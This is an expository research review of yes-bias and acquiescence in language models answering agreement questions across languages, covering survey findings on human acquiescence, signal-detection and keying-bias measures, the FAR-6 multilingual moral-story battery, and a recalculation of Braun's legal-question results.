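# Yes-bias and agreement tendencies in language models answering multilingual questions

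## Agreement questions and the human tendency to say yes

Yes-bias is a tendency to answer "yes" more often than the respondent's judgment of the content explains. It matters for the study of language models because researchers often question a model the way a pollster questions a voter. They ask whether it agrees with a statement and treat the share of yes answers as the model's opinion. Many of them compare these shares across languages. But the share depends on both the model's judgment of the statement and its tendency to answer questions of that kind in a certain way, and this tendency can change from one language to the next even when the judgment stays the same.

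Suppose a researcher gives a model a short story in which a man finds a wallet and keeps the cash, then asks "Was it wrong?" a hundred times in English and a hundred times in Polish. The model answers "yes" 70 times in English and 55 times in Polish (the numbers are invented), so it looks stricter in English. The researcher then asks the opposite question, "Was it right?", a hundred times in each language and gets 50 yes answers in English and 35 in Polish. Counting each "no" to this question as a vote for "wrong" gives 50 votes in English and 65 in Polish. Averaged over the two wordings, each language has 60 votes for "wrong". The model's judgment was the same in both languages, and the 15-point gap on the first question came entirely from a tendency to say yes in English and a weaker tendency to say no in Polish.

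With other numbers, the judgments might have differed, but the first pair of yes rates can't show whether they did. Survey researchers know this problem well from studying people. Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024) point out in *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons* that comparing countries by their average answers assumes that people everywhere use the answer options in the same way, and that where they don't, the averages also reflect the difference in usage.

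An agreement question, such as "Was it wrong?", puts forward a statement and asks for yes or no, agree or disagree, or true or false. A yes-bias is a tendency to answer "yes" more often than the answerer's judgment explains, and a no-bias is the same tendency toward "no". Acquiescence is survey researchers' older term for people's tendency to endorse statements regardless of content. Yes-bias and acquiescence overlap but are not interchangeable, because someone who answers "yes" to "Do you disagree that it was wrong?" has said yes but rejected the statement that it was wrong.

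### How large the habit is in people

Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, a review of the field, defines acquiescence as "the tendency to endorse any assertion made in a question, regardless of its content". In one demonstration he describes, experimenters ask people no question and tell them to guess whether the experimenter has the answer "agree" or "disagree" in mind. People guess "agree" much more often.

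He estimates the average effect at about 10%, based on several kinds of comparison. Across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with an assertion, while 42% disagreed with its opposite. The two figures should match if people answered by content alone. Across seven studies, 22% agreed with both a statement and its reversal, and 10% disagreed with both. In another eight, 14% more people agreed with an assertion than chose the same view when the question laid out both sides. These comparisons measure slightly different things. In the first, the habit raises agreement with the assertion and lowers disagreement with its opposite, so a 10-point gap means that each figure is off by about 5 points if the two effects are equal. In the last, it presumably changes only one of the figures. The 10% is therefore a rough estimate, and comparing it with a figure for language models requires checking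 which gap that figure describes.

The tendency to say yes also depends on who fills in the questionnaire. In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) reran an experiment by Hill and Roberts that randomly showed respondents either a claim ("Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump") or its denial. They measured the bias as the share accepting the claim minus the share rejecting the denial, with "not sure" counting as half. The gap was 14.7 points in the original data from the online platform Lucid, 11.7 in an August 2025 rerun on the same platform with 2,193 respondents, and 4.9 on a better panel with 3,036 respondents.

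In the original data, people who reported a postgraduate education also acquiesced most, although decades of research had found the opposite. That pattern vanished on the better panel, and Cruz and colleagues attribute it to inattentive and fraudulent respondents. Attention checks didn't fully remove the pattern. One group may therefore appear readier to agree than another because fewer of its members were paying attention, and the same problem can affect comparisons between countries.

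### Why people say yes

Some explanations are social. Respondents may defer to an interviewer or researcher they see as having higher status, agree out of politeness, or have agreeable personalities. The evidence Krosnick collects for these explanations is weaker than one might expect. Some studies find more acquiescence among people of lower social status, but just as many don't. People who acquiesce are somewhat more extraverted and cooperative, but neither link is strong. Some studies found that they also give in to other people's views, but more did not.

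Krosnick prefers to explain the tendency by low effort. People settle for an answer that is good enough, which he calls satisficing. Most people look first for reasons to agree with a statement, and they say yes if they tire before considering reasons to disagree. In a more extreme version, they skip the search and pick "agree" because it is easy and courteous, so politeness still plays a part as a shortcut. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* describes a related account, in which people automatically accept a statement when they understand it, and rejecting it takes a second, effortful step that they may skip.

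Much of the evidence fits the low-effort view. Acquiescence is more common among people with more limited cognitive skills, among tired respondents, and in telephone interviews, where people presumably feel less accountable than they do face to face.

People also acquiesce more when questions are hard, and those who say they are guessing at a true/false question choose "true" more often than "false". But people who are less confident in their opinions, or care less about the topic, do not acquiesce more. This is the only finding that Krosnick concedes against the low-effort account. It isn't obvious why not knowing the answer seems to increase acquiescence when having a weak opinion or little interest does not.

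The habit isn't a fixed trait either. A person's tendency to acquiesce correlates at about .75 with their tendency a month later, but at only .35 after four years. Within one questionnaire, people treat neighbouring items more alike than distant ones, perhaps because of a passing mood. A person's acquiescence on one set of yes/no questions correlates at only .16 with their acquiescence on another set, compared with .34 for agree/disagree questions. A single number for how much a respondent says yes is therefore a simplification even for people.

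### Two remedies

The first standard remedy is to ask the question both ways round, as the researcher did with the wallet. Survey designers use the term keying for the direction of a question, meaning which of two opposed terms it names, such as "wrong" or "right". If half the items on a scale run each way, a habit of agreeing raises the score on one half and lowers it on the other, so the effects tend to cancel. *Measuring single constructs by single items*, a paper on short personality tests, warns that they cancel completely only if both kinds of item provoke the same amount of acquiescence and the habit works the same way when an item contains a negation, as reversed items often do. Both conditions are unlikely to hold. Even when the effects do cancel, a respondent who agrees with everything scores in the middle of a balanced scale and is indistinguishable by that score from someone with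 moderate views.

The other remedy is to have respondents choose between stated options, so they have no single claim to agree with. For example, "Is this clause valid?" becomes "Is this clause valid or void?" Cruz and colleagues recommend this in most cases, and cite the 2020 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, which gave respondents both versions of a claim and asked which was more likely to be true. They keep random keying for cases where a researcher needs an agree/disagree format. Stated options introduce their own bias because people tend to choose the ones they see first on a page or hear last over the phone, so the order has to vary as well.

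### Countries, languages and translations

Readiness to agree differs fairly consistently between countries. Smith, Vignoles and colleagues, in *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*, describe an earlier analysis by Smith of seven international surveys, each covering at least 34 nations. He measured a nation's acquiescence by adding up its average agreement with unrelated items. Estimates from different surveys correlated at between .5 and .7, although the questions and samples differed. This is good evidence that the habit of agreeing holds across topics, but none of the surveys contained reversed items, so sincere enthusiasm for many things would also have raised a nation's score. Johnson and colleagues used a stricter measure in 10 nations, counting how often people agreed with both of two opposed statements.

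In *Acquiescence response styles*, Rammstedt, Danner and Bosnjak analysed a representative sample of almost 40,000 people in 20 European countries and traced 15% of the variance in acquiescence to differences between countries in corruption and collectivism (roughly, how far people define themselves through their groups). That is enough to distort a ranking of countries by opinion. Education and conservatism explained some of the variation among people within a country.

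In *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?*, Harzing (2017) summarises her own study of 26 countries. Japan had the lowest acquiescence, or tendency to agree. Acquiescence was also low in Northern and Western Europe, and higher in Southern Europe and most of Latin America. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of family values across Europe, cites a similar split, with higher acquiescence in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England.

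Researchers agree less on why acquiescence varies between countries than on where it is strongest. Studies repeatedly link it to collectivism, but Harzing found more acquiescence in countries with high power distance (acceptance of unequal power), while Johnson and colleagues found more in countries with low power distance. A culture's tendency to say yes also depends partly on the answer format. Smith, Vignoles and colleagues compared two formats across 55 cultural groups in 33 nations. On an agree/disagree scale, acquiescence was strongest in cultures that prize harmony and similarity with others. When people were instead given a description of a person and asked "how much like you is this?", it was strongest in cultures that prize self-reliance.

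These findings do not isolate the effect of language, because people who answer in Japanese mostly live in Japan, went to school there, and read a translated questionnaire. Differences within a single country show that these factors are only loosely linked. In Harzing's data, Malaysian-born Chinese respondents answered in a style between that of Malays and that of respondents in China and Hong Kong. Javeline (1999), in *Response Effects in Polite Cultures*, ran six question-wording experiments on 1,986 adults in Kazakhstan and found acquiescence throughout, but more among ethnic Kazakhs than ethnic Russians.

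Varying the language within each country helps separate the effect of language from that of country. Harzing (2004), in *Does Language Influence Response Styles?*, gave university students in 14 countries a questionnaire in either English or their native language, assigned as randomly as her collaborators could manage. She looked only at questions on which native-language answers differed from those of British students. The two language versions produced significantly different answers in 25 of 51 comparisons on cultural values, 16 of 34 on what makes an ideal job, and 5 of 21 on reasons for choosing a course, which she had picked as a neutral topic.

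So language can change answers within one country, in this case the relative weight students gave to different values. These differences don't reflect acquiescence, because Harzing first standardised each student's scores, which removes a general tendency to agree. The design doesn't remove the effects of translation, however, and it adds a complication because English was a foreign language for these students. Her 26-country study suggests that this matters. Students gave more middle-of-the-scale answers on English questionnaires and more extreme ones in their native language, and those with better English showed less of this preference for the middle. In *Language effects in international mail surveys* (2018), Harzing also reports that differences between 24 countries were larger in the native languages than in English on all but 4 of 68 questions. Both culture and hedging in a language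 people don't fully command may contribute to that pattern, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

Using a language model removes part of the difficulty, since the same model can answer in every language. Translation remains a problem, and researchers can easily introduce others. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models agreement questions in English, German and Polish, but used different legal texts and tasks in each language. His design can show how rewording a question affects answers within a language, but not that a model says yes more readily in Polish than in German.

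### How a language model comes to answer "yes"

A language model computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next in a text. After the wallet story and the line "Was it wrong? Answer Yes or No", it might assign 0.55 to "Yes", 0.40 to "No", and spread the rest over thousands of alternatives. A separate routine then picks one. If it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling), a hundred repetitions give about 55 yes answers. If it always picks the most likely word, all hundred answers are yes. A setting called temperature (T) changes the draw by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling, so at T = 0.5 the same model would give about 65 yes answers. The share of yes answers therefore depends on the picking rule as well as the model's probabilities. Braun used a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

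A model's probability of answering "Yes" comes from its training. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. They then train it to follow instructions, using examples of good replies and usually also ratings of the model's own replies. Without the second stage, a model might well continue a question with another question. Either stage can raise or lower the odds of "Yes" for reasons unrelated to what the question is about, such as how often the word follows questions of that form or which replies the raters liked. German "ja" and Polish "tak" appear in different patterns in the training text, so their odds may differ from those of "Yes". Many newer models write out reasoning before they answer, and the odds of the final word then also depend on that reasoning.

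Few of the explanations for why people say yes apply automatically to language models. Braun sent each question as a separate request, so there was no long questionnaire to get tired of, and a standard model doesn't do less computation per word when a question is dull. There was also no interviewer of higher standing to defer to. A model may still learn courteous agreement from text that polite people wrote, or from raters who liked it, and reproduce it without the motive. Doubt perhaps has the closest counterpart, since a model can be split almost evenly between "Yes" and "No", so that a small influence decides the answer. But the even split doesn't determine which answer that influence will favor. In Braun's English tests it favored "no", the reverse of what survey researchers find in people.

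## How a lean toward yes is measured

A model that answers "yes" to 65% of a set of questions may or may not have a yes-bias, because "yes" may be the right answer to 20% of them, or 65%, or 90%. If the questions have correct answers, researchers can compare the model's yes rate with the answer key. Moral and political questions mostly have no key, so researchers have to compare the model's own answers to opposite questions.

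### With an answer key

A simple measure of a lean toward yes is the share of questions to which the model answers "yes" minus the share whose correct answer is "yes". *HallusionBench* (2023), a test for models that answer questions about images, uses this difference. It improves on a raw yes rate, but it depends on the mix of questions. For example, a hypothetical model might answer "yes" to 90% of the questions whose correct answer is "yes" and to 40% of those whose correct answer is "no", whatever the mix. On a test with equal numbers of both, it answers "yes" 65% of the time, 15 points too often. If "yes" is correct for 80% of the questions, it answers "yes" 80% of the time and looks unbiased. If "yes" is correct for 90%, it answers "yes" 85% of the time and seems to lean toward "no".

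Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint sounds and sights, avoids this problem by keeping the two percentages separate. The hit rate H is how often the model answers "yes" when "yes" is correct (0.90 here), and the false-alarm rate F is how often it answers "yes" when "no" is correct (0.40). Each rate comes from only one kind of question, so the mix of questions doesn't affect it.

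The theory assumes that every question gives the answerer some amount of evidence for "yes", and that the answerer says "yes" whenever this amount passes a threshold. The evidence varies from question to question along a bell curve, and the curve for questions whose answer is "yes" sits higher than the curve for the others. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas for the distance between the curves (sensitivity, d′) and the position of the threshold (the criterion, c):

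d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is about 1.28 and z(0.40) is about −0.25. The invented model therefore has c = −(1.28 − 0.25)/2, or about −0.51. A negative c means a lean toward "yes", zero means no lean, and a positive c means a lean toward "no". The model's d′ is about 1.53. A model with the same d′ and no lean would have a hit rate of 0.78 and a false-alarm rate of 0.22, so the lean toward "yes" raises the invented model's hit rate by 12 percentage points and its false-alarm rate by 18.

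Accuracy can hide a lean toward "yes" or "no". A second invented model with H = 0.60 and F = 0.10 has the same d′ as the first and a c of +0.51, and both models get 75% right on a balanced test. Dong and colleagues found a real pair like this on When2Call, a test of whether models know when to use a software tool. Two small open models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, scored 0.65 and 0.64, but gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even where it should have, and Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) guards against this by scoring a model on its accuracy on "yes" questions or on "no" questions, whichever is lower, so a model that always says "yes" scores 0. This penalises a strong lean but doesn't show its direction, so the two invented models would both score 0.60.

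The criterion also has no finite value if a model says "yes" to everything, because both rates are then 1 and z is infinite. Researchers commonly add half a "yes" to the count and one to the number of questions, which keeps c finite but makes it depend on the size of the test. An always-yes model gets a c of about −2.3 with 50 questions of each kind and −3.1 with 500. Extreme values of c therefore show that a lean is strong but don't measure its strength well.

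A model's value of c also depends on the prompt. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open models and their further-trained versions whether German texts came from a human or an AI. OLMo 2 answered "AI" for 89% of short chat messages when the prompt named the two options in one order and for 0% when the order was reversed. In 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. In such conditions c is near its limit, and anything the researcher changes can hardly shift it.

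Even a well-measured c doesn't show why a model says "no". Dong and colleagues asked models whether using a tool in a given situation was "a wise choice", for example a humidifier in a very dry room. Most of the models said "yes" less often than they should have. To find out whether they were too cautious about tools or favoured the word "No", the researchers put the same cases to 16 models in reversed wordings, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?".

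Three Gemma models, phi-4 and a Mistral model said "yes" to 19–36% of the "wise" questions and 75–90% of the reversed ones, so they were cautious about tools under either wording. Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B said "yes" to 15–20% of the "wise" questions. All but one of these four also said "yes" to only 9–26% of the reversed questions, which means they usually answered "no" under either wording. On the first wording alone, all nine models look biased toward "no". An answer key therefore isn't enough if every question is worded in the same direction, and a researcher who wants to isolate a habit of answering "yes" or "no" has to reverse the wording as well.

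### Without an answer key

Reversed wordings can also do the job alone, which matters for questions such as whether an act was wrong. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, define the two quantities that the comparison needs. They first fix a reference proposition, for example "the act was wrong". Then q_p is the share of replies asserting it when the question names that term ("Was it wrong?"), and q_np is the share asserting it when the question names the opposite ("Was it right?"). Under "Was it right?", a "no" counts as asserting that the act was wrong. The judgment score s and the keying bias b are

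s = (q_p + q_np) / 2

b = (q_p − q_np) / 2

Here is an invented model answering in two languages:

| | Yes to "Was it wrong?" | Yes to "Was it right?" | q_p | q_np | s | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 60% | 10% | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| Language B | 75% | 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

A researcher would find the model 15 points more lenient in language A by asking only "Was it wrong?", but 15 points stricter by asking only "Was it right?" As with the wallet story, the whole gap comes from a habit, here a lean toward "no" in A.

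If a habit raises the chance of "yes" by b under both wordings, then q_p is s + b and q_np is s − b. Half their sum is s, the judgment without the habit, and half their difference is b. We can also get b directly from the yes rates. Without the habit, the yes rates for two opposite questions should add up to 100%, so b is half the amount by which their sum exceeds 100%. In language A they add up to 70%, which is 30 points short, so b is −0.15.

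Figures from different studies need converting before they can be compared. b has the opposite sign to c, so a negative b means a lean toward "no". Krosnick's ten-study comparison of people's answers to opposite assertions converts to a b of +0.05. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026), which covers ten models' answers to twenty moral dilemmas, doesn't divide by two, so a b of −0.15 would appear there as −0.30. Braun used a different baseline. He measured how a model's number of positive answers changed when he turned a neutral choice between A and B into a yes/no question, so his baseline includes any preference for the letter A or B.

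### When "no" to both questions is sincere

In the formulas, "right" and "wrong" are exact opposites, but an act can be neither. Someone who thinks leaving a party early is neither can honestly answer "no" to both questions. This gives q_p = 0 and q_np = 1, so b = −0.5, the largest no-bias the scale allows, even though the person has no habit of saying "no".

The distortion is proportional to the share of "neither" judgments. Suppose that in language A the model's judgment was "wrong" 60% of the time, "right" 10% and "neither" 30%. Sincere answers would then produce the same yes rates as in the table. The b of −0.15 would measure the "neither" judgments, and the s of 0.75 would be misleading because it counts half of them as "wrong" and half as "right". The 15-point gap between the languages on "Was it wrong?" would be a real difference in judgment.

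The weakest point of the method seems to be that it treats "approve" and "oppose" as intended complements, which Huang acknowledges. He notes that a model with no preference between two courses of action would still get a bias of zero if it answered each question at random. But a person with no view would more naturally say "no" to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?", and a model may well do the same.

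In Huang and colleagues' data, b leans toward "no", and does so more on stories about acceptable acts than on stories about clear violations. Sincere double noes would produce this pattern, since "right" is an odd word for an act that is merely harmless. But a habit of answering "no" could also produce it, because nearly all the models condemn the violations firmly, and a habit has little effect on firm judgments, as explained below.

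Using several pairs of terms helps somewhat. Huang and colleagues average over four pairs in each language (three in Japanese), including wrong/right and oppose/support, so the gap between any one pair matters less. Most such pairs still leave room for "neither". "Wrong" and "not wrong" would be true opposites, but asking about "not wrong" requires a negative question, to which a "yes" is ambiguous.

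### Translation and undecided replies

Comparing b across languages also assumes that the two terms have the same gap between them in each language. If the word for "right" is stronger praise in one language than in another, a model will answer no to both questions more often in that language, which will look like a no-bias. German "falsch" means both "morally wrong" and "incorrect", so even a careful translator can't always preserve the contrast.

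Huang and colleagues had models choose between lettered statements and compared the story-by-story scores that different pairs of evaluative terms produced. Changing the pair while keeping the model and language the same gave a median correlation of 0.82, while changing the model and keeping the language and terms the same gave 0.72. The choice of terms therefore affected the stories' relative scores somewhat less than the choice of model did. Because translation necessarily changes the terms, it can affect these scores too.

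The result also depends on how replies that take no side are counted. Suppose that out of 100 replies, 45 call an act wrong, 15 call it right and 40 say that it depends. Dropping the undecided replies gives a share of 0.75 for "wrong". Counting each as half a vote, as Cruz and colleagues did with "not sure", gives 0.65. If a model is undecided more often in one language than in another, dropping those replies can create or hide a difference in judgment between the languages.

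Huang and colleagues drop undecided replies. This hardly matters for yes/no openings and lettered answers, where 99% of replies take a side, but only 85% do when models may answer in a free sentence. When they instead counted undecided sentences as half a yes, the free-sentence results didn't move closer to the lettered ones. This is a modest argument for dropping undecided replies, since the lettered format leaves a model almost no way to stay undecided.

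### Why firm judgments hide a habit

A model that is certain an act was wrong will answer "yes" to "Was it wrong?" and "no" to "Was it right?" nearly every time, even if it usually leans toward one answer. Neither q_p nor q_np can exceed 1, so when s = 0.95 the keying bias can be at most 0.05 in either direction.

Huang describes the effect with a curve. He first estimated each model's stance on a dilemma from ratings, without any yes/no question, on a scale from −1 to +1. He then modelled the probability that the model endorses a course of action as

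P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(stance ± m)/w))

where m is the push that comes from the form of the question, with a plus sign for one wording and a minus sign for the other, and w is how gradually the answers change as the stance changes. Take m = 0.2 and w = 0.2 (invented values). On a dilemma where the model's stance is 0, it endorses the action 73% of the time under one wording and 27% under the other, a b of 0.23. Where its stance is 0.8, the figures are 99% and 95%, and b falls to 0.02. The push was the same both times.

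A b near zero is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how firm the judgments were. Huang found three models with small average biases for different reasons. GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning switched off was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas. Any push would have shown on those dilemmas, and none did, so the model was robust. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three. According to the fit, its small average bias came from two large pushes, one toward "no" and one toward the first option, which mostly didn't show in its answers. Claude Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting switched so abruptly from one answer to the other that the data gave little information about m.

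Differences in confidence can also distort comparisons between languages. If a model is more confident in its moral judgments in English than in Korean, its b will be smaller in English even if the push toward yes is equally strong. Reporting b separately for contested and clear-cut stories partly fixes this, but it requires enough contested stories.

### The FAR-6 battery

The largest study to apply s and b across languages is by Huang, Lu and Cai. Using a set of questions they call the FAR-6 battery, they gave eight models the same moral stories in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French, and collected about 1.1 million replies. The models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5; OpenAI's GPT-6 luna and GPT-6.1 sol; Mistral Medium 3.5; Qwen3.8-27B; and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

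Each language has up to 105 stories. Eighty-five come from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, short descriptions of behaviour that English-speaking raters had already scored for wrongness, and the researchers wrote the other 20. Before running any model, they sorted the stories into 26 acceptable, 46 contested and 33 violations. Korean and French have only 45 stories each, 15 of each kind.

Each story comes with up to four forms of question. A plain question asks "Was what Finn did wrong?", an alternative question offers "wrong or right?", an or-not question ends in "or not?", and a negative question begins "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?". The researchers also vary the answer format, which can be a free sentence, a sentence that opens with a verdict word, a sentence that opens with yes or no, or a single letter that stands for a complete statement such as "I oppose what Elsa did". They don't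 run every combination, but they ask every question in both keyings and present the lettered options in both orders.

Replies are then classified in two ways. A fixed rule uses the opening word or letter, taking "yes" to affirm the term that the question names and "no" to affirm its opposite. It counts German "doch" and French "si", which speakers use to contradict a negative, as "yes". Claude Sonnet 5 also judges whether the whole reply asserts the reference proposition, asserts its opposite, takes both sides or takes no position. Comparing the two readings shows when an opening "yes" conflicts with the sentence after it, which happens mostly after negative questions. The judge read all the free and verdict-first replies and all the yes/no-first replies to plain and negative questions, but only about 4% of the rest.

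To get s and b for a story, the researchers first compute the share of replies to each exact question that assert the reference proposition. They average these shares over repeated runs, then over the two option orders, and finally combine the two keyings. Averaging in stages keeps a wording with more usable replies from dominating the result. A story counts only if it has replies that take a side under both keyings.

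The measurement depends heavily on the judge's labels, and the checks on them are fairly thorough. GPT-6 astra agreed with the judge on 95.5% of 4,590 replies, and Claude Fable 5 agreed on 97.2% of 4,530. Almost all the disagreements were about whether a reply took a side at all. GPT-6 astra reversed the judge's verdict on only 10 replies, and Claude Fable 5 on only 9. When the judge reread 300 identical prompts, it gave the same label 96.3% of the time in one set and 97.7% in another.

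Native readers labelled 100 replies in each of Chinese, English, German and Japanese without seeing the machine judge's labels or the models' names. They agreed with the judge on 95.5% of the 400 replies and never chose the opposite side. In all 18 disagreements, the judge had labelled the reply as taking both sides and the reader had not, typically because the reply took a side and then added a reservation. If anything, the judge excludes a few hedged opinions that a human would count.

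In a further check, stronger judges reviewed cases where an answer's opening word conflicted with the original judge's reading of the sentence. Such conflicts are rare on plain questions, and the stronger judges upheld the original reading in only about half of them, so roughly half are probably the original judge's mistakes. Conflicts are far more common after negative questions, and there the stronger judges upheld the original reading in 93–96% of cases.

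Agreement between judges can't rule out an error they share, and the judge is one of the eight models tested. The researchers did three of the four native readings themselves. All eight models ran with reasoning off, at a low setting or at the provider's default, so the battery doesn't show how they would answer after long deliberation.

Two translation services and two language models produced the versions of each story in each language. An automatic screen flagged 184 versions, and the researchers held out 71 of them after reading them. They wrote the questions and instructions separately in each language instead of translating them. Native speakers reviewed the English, Chinese, German and Japanese material, but not the Korean or French. No human labelled any Korean or French replies either, so only other models have checked the judge in those two languages. The Korean and French figures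 also rest on fewer than half as many stories as those for the other languages.

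## Which way models lean, by language

Early tests for acquiescence in language models used English questions and didn't reverse them. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested nine models for five response biases known from human surveys, including acquiescence. To test for acquiescence, they turned two-option questions into leading yes-or-no questions. One original item asks whether people on social media think of themselves more as sharers or as receivers of news. The leading version begins "wouldn't you say" and suggests that the respondent is mostly a sharer. An acquiescent respondent should say "yes" to the leading version more often than they pick "sharer" in the original.

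No model matched people on all five habits, and the acquiescence items gave no consistent pattern. The models' answers also shifted after rewordings that make no difference to people. This weakens any single result, because a shift toward "yes" after a leading question may reflect a general sensitivity to wording rather than a tendency to agree. Training on human ratings made the models less sensitive to rewordings that sway people and more sensitive to those that don't, according to the summary in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*.

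Braun adds that only 176 of the questions dealt with acquiescence, and that "yes" to a question beginning "wouldn't you say" is ambiguous. The models were from the generation of Llama 2 and GPT-3, so the study is now mostly of historical interest. But Braun used the same basic comparison between a neutral choice and a yes/no question.

### Legal questions in English, German and Polish

Braun asked five models from 2024 and early 2025 7,595 questions about legal texts. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small-24B, gemma-2-27b, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o. The questions come from nine tasks, seven of them in English. The English tasks include deciding whether a sentence defines a term, whether a contract clause caps a party's liability, and whether evidence is hearsay. The German task is to spot void clauses in consumer contracts, and the Polish task is to spot abusive clauses.

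He asked each question in five ways. The neutral version offers two named options, such as "Cap" and "Uncapped". The other four ask for yes or no: "Does the clause specify a cap?", "Do you agree that the clause specifies a cap?", "Don't you agree...?" and "Do you disagree...?". In the first two of these, "yes" means the same as the first neutral option, so an acquiescent model should answer "yes" more often than it chose that option in the neutral version.

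In English, by contrast, moving from the two named options to the plain yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to the second option in all five models, by between 31% and 203%. These percentages partly reflect how rarely some models had chosen the second option when it was named. Gemma's 144% increase is a rise from 12% to 29% of its answers, while GPT-4o's 70% increase is larger in percentage points, from 37% to 63%.

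In German, two models moved strongly toward "no", one moved slightly in the same direction, and two moved toward "yes". In Polish, four of the five models moved toward "no", by between 21% and 536%, and the "Do you agree" version gave a different pattern. Braun found no clear trend in either language. Each language has only one dataset, while English has seven, so the lack of a pattern could be due to the particular clauses as easily as to the language.

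The English result depends heavily on one task. Questions about liability caps make up more than a third of the English material. Without them, the changes in Braun's counts become +27%, +56%, +31%, −9% and −11%, so three models still move toward "no" and two move slightly toward "yes".

### What the two-option question measures

The size of a shift toward "no" also depends on whether the neutral question was a fair starting point. In one small English task, the models read 84 contract clauses and had to say whether each restricts a party from soliciting the other's customers. Half of them do. The neutral and the yes/no versions asked the question in exactly the same words and differed only in the answers they allowed. With "Restricted" and "Unrestricted" as the options, all five models answered "Restricted" for every clause. With yes and no, they said "yes" to between 37 and 45 clauses and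 got 94–98% right. (The instructions for this task described liability caps, apparently by mistake, but they were the same for both versions.)

The models had chosen the first option far too often, and asking a yes/no question corrected this, although Braun's measure counts the correction as a massive shift toward "no". Similarly, in the liability-cap task, four models answered "Cap" for at least 1,178 of the 1,246 clauses, although only half of the clauses contain a cap. Perhaps the models avoided "Uncapped" because a clause about some other subject doesn't state that liability is unlimited.

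A model's lean can also be measured by comparing its "yes" rate with the answer key, in which "yes" was correct for 49% of the English questions. On the plain yes/no version, Llama-3.1-8B said "yes" to 59% and Gemma to 71%, so both leaned toward "yes". The other three models said "yes" to 37–38% and leaned toward "no". The Polish answer key looks too unreliable for this comparison. On the two-option question, all five models chose "abusive" more often for clauses labeled safe than for clauses labeled abusive, which is worse than guessing. The labels may have been swapped.

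### Does "no" win whatever it means?

Braun's main conclusion is that models favour the word "no" itself rather than the act of disagreeing. His evidence comes from the "Do you disagree" version, where "no" means that the model accepts the statement. He reasons that if models still say "no" more often there, they must favour the word.

Braun's comparison of "no" answers is flawed. In the "disagree" version, Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" 1,390 times in English. Braun compares this with the 479 times it chose the second neutral option and reports an increase of 190%. But "no" now corresponds to the first option, which the model had chosen 2,915 times, so its "no" answers actually fell by 52%. With the same correction, they fell in all five models, by between 31% and 85%.

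Even the corrected comparison relies on the neutral question, whose first option is inflated. Pairing "Do you agree" with "Do you disagree" avoids that question and gives the keying bias b, which is half the amount by which the sum of the two yes rates exceeds 100%. Braun doesn't calculate b. The last three columns of the table below and the comparison with the answer key were calculated for this report from his published counts.

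| Model | Rise in second-option answers, English | Yes rate minus correct rate, English | b, English | b, German | b, Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 190% | +10 points | +0.13 | −0.02 | +0.14 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 203% | −11 points | +0.10 | −0.07 | +0.08 |
| gemma-2-27b | 144% | +21 points | +0.14 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 31% | −12 points | +0.15 | +0.17 | +0.31 |
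| GPT-4o | 70% | −13 points | −0.01 | 0.00 | +0.16 |

Depending on the baseline, the same English answers show a lean toward "no" in all five models, in three, or in none worth mentioning. With reversed questions, four models lean toward "yes" in English and all five do in Polish. Results in German are mixed. Llama-3.3-70B has a b of +0.15 because it said "yes" to 38% of the "agree" questions and 92% of the "disagree" questions, which add up to 130%.

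Those two figures also help explain the many "no" answers that Braun saw. In both cases the model rejected the claim that the clause had the named feature, answering "no" or "yes" as the question required. This is clearest on the liability cap task, where b lies between −0.03 and +0.04 for Mistral, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o. Averaged over both wordings, these models accept only 14–24% of the clauses as caps, although half of them are. They seem to have judged the clauses too strictly, which would explain the result without a preference for either word.

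### How far to trust the recalculation

A positive b could also come from misreading. If a model overlooks the "dis" in "disagree", it gives the same answer to both questions, and b is positive whenever that answer is usually "yes". Something like this happened in the definitions task. A model that understands "Do you disagree that the sentence is defining a term?" should say "yes" mainly to sentences that aren't definitions. Mistral instead said "yes" to 97% of the real definitions and 67% of the other sentences. Gemma (76% and 36%) and Llama-3.1-8B (56% and 22%) also said "yes" more often to real definitions.

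Leaving out the definitions lowers the English b to between +0.04 and +0.10 in the four models that lean toward "yes", while GPT-4o stays at −0.01. Misreading therefore explains much of the lean, but perhaps not all of it. Some misreading may remain in the other tasks, where it is harder to detect.

The counts are also in doubt, because Braun's text reverses the "disagree" answers shown in his table. The table is probably right. If the text were right, GPT-4o would have got 95% of the customer-solicitation clauses wrong under this wording, after getting 95% right on the plain question.

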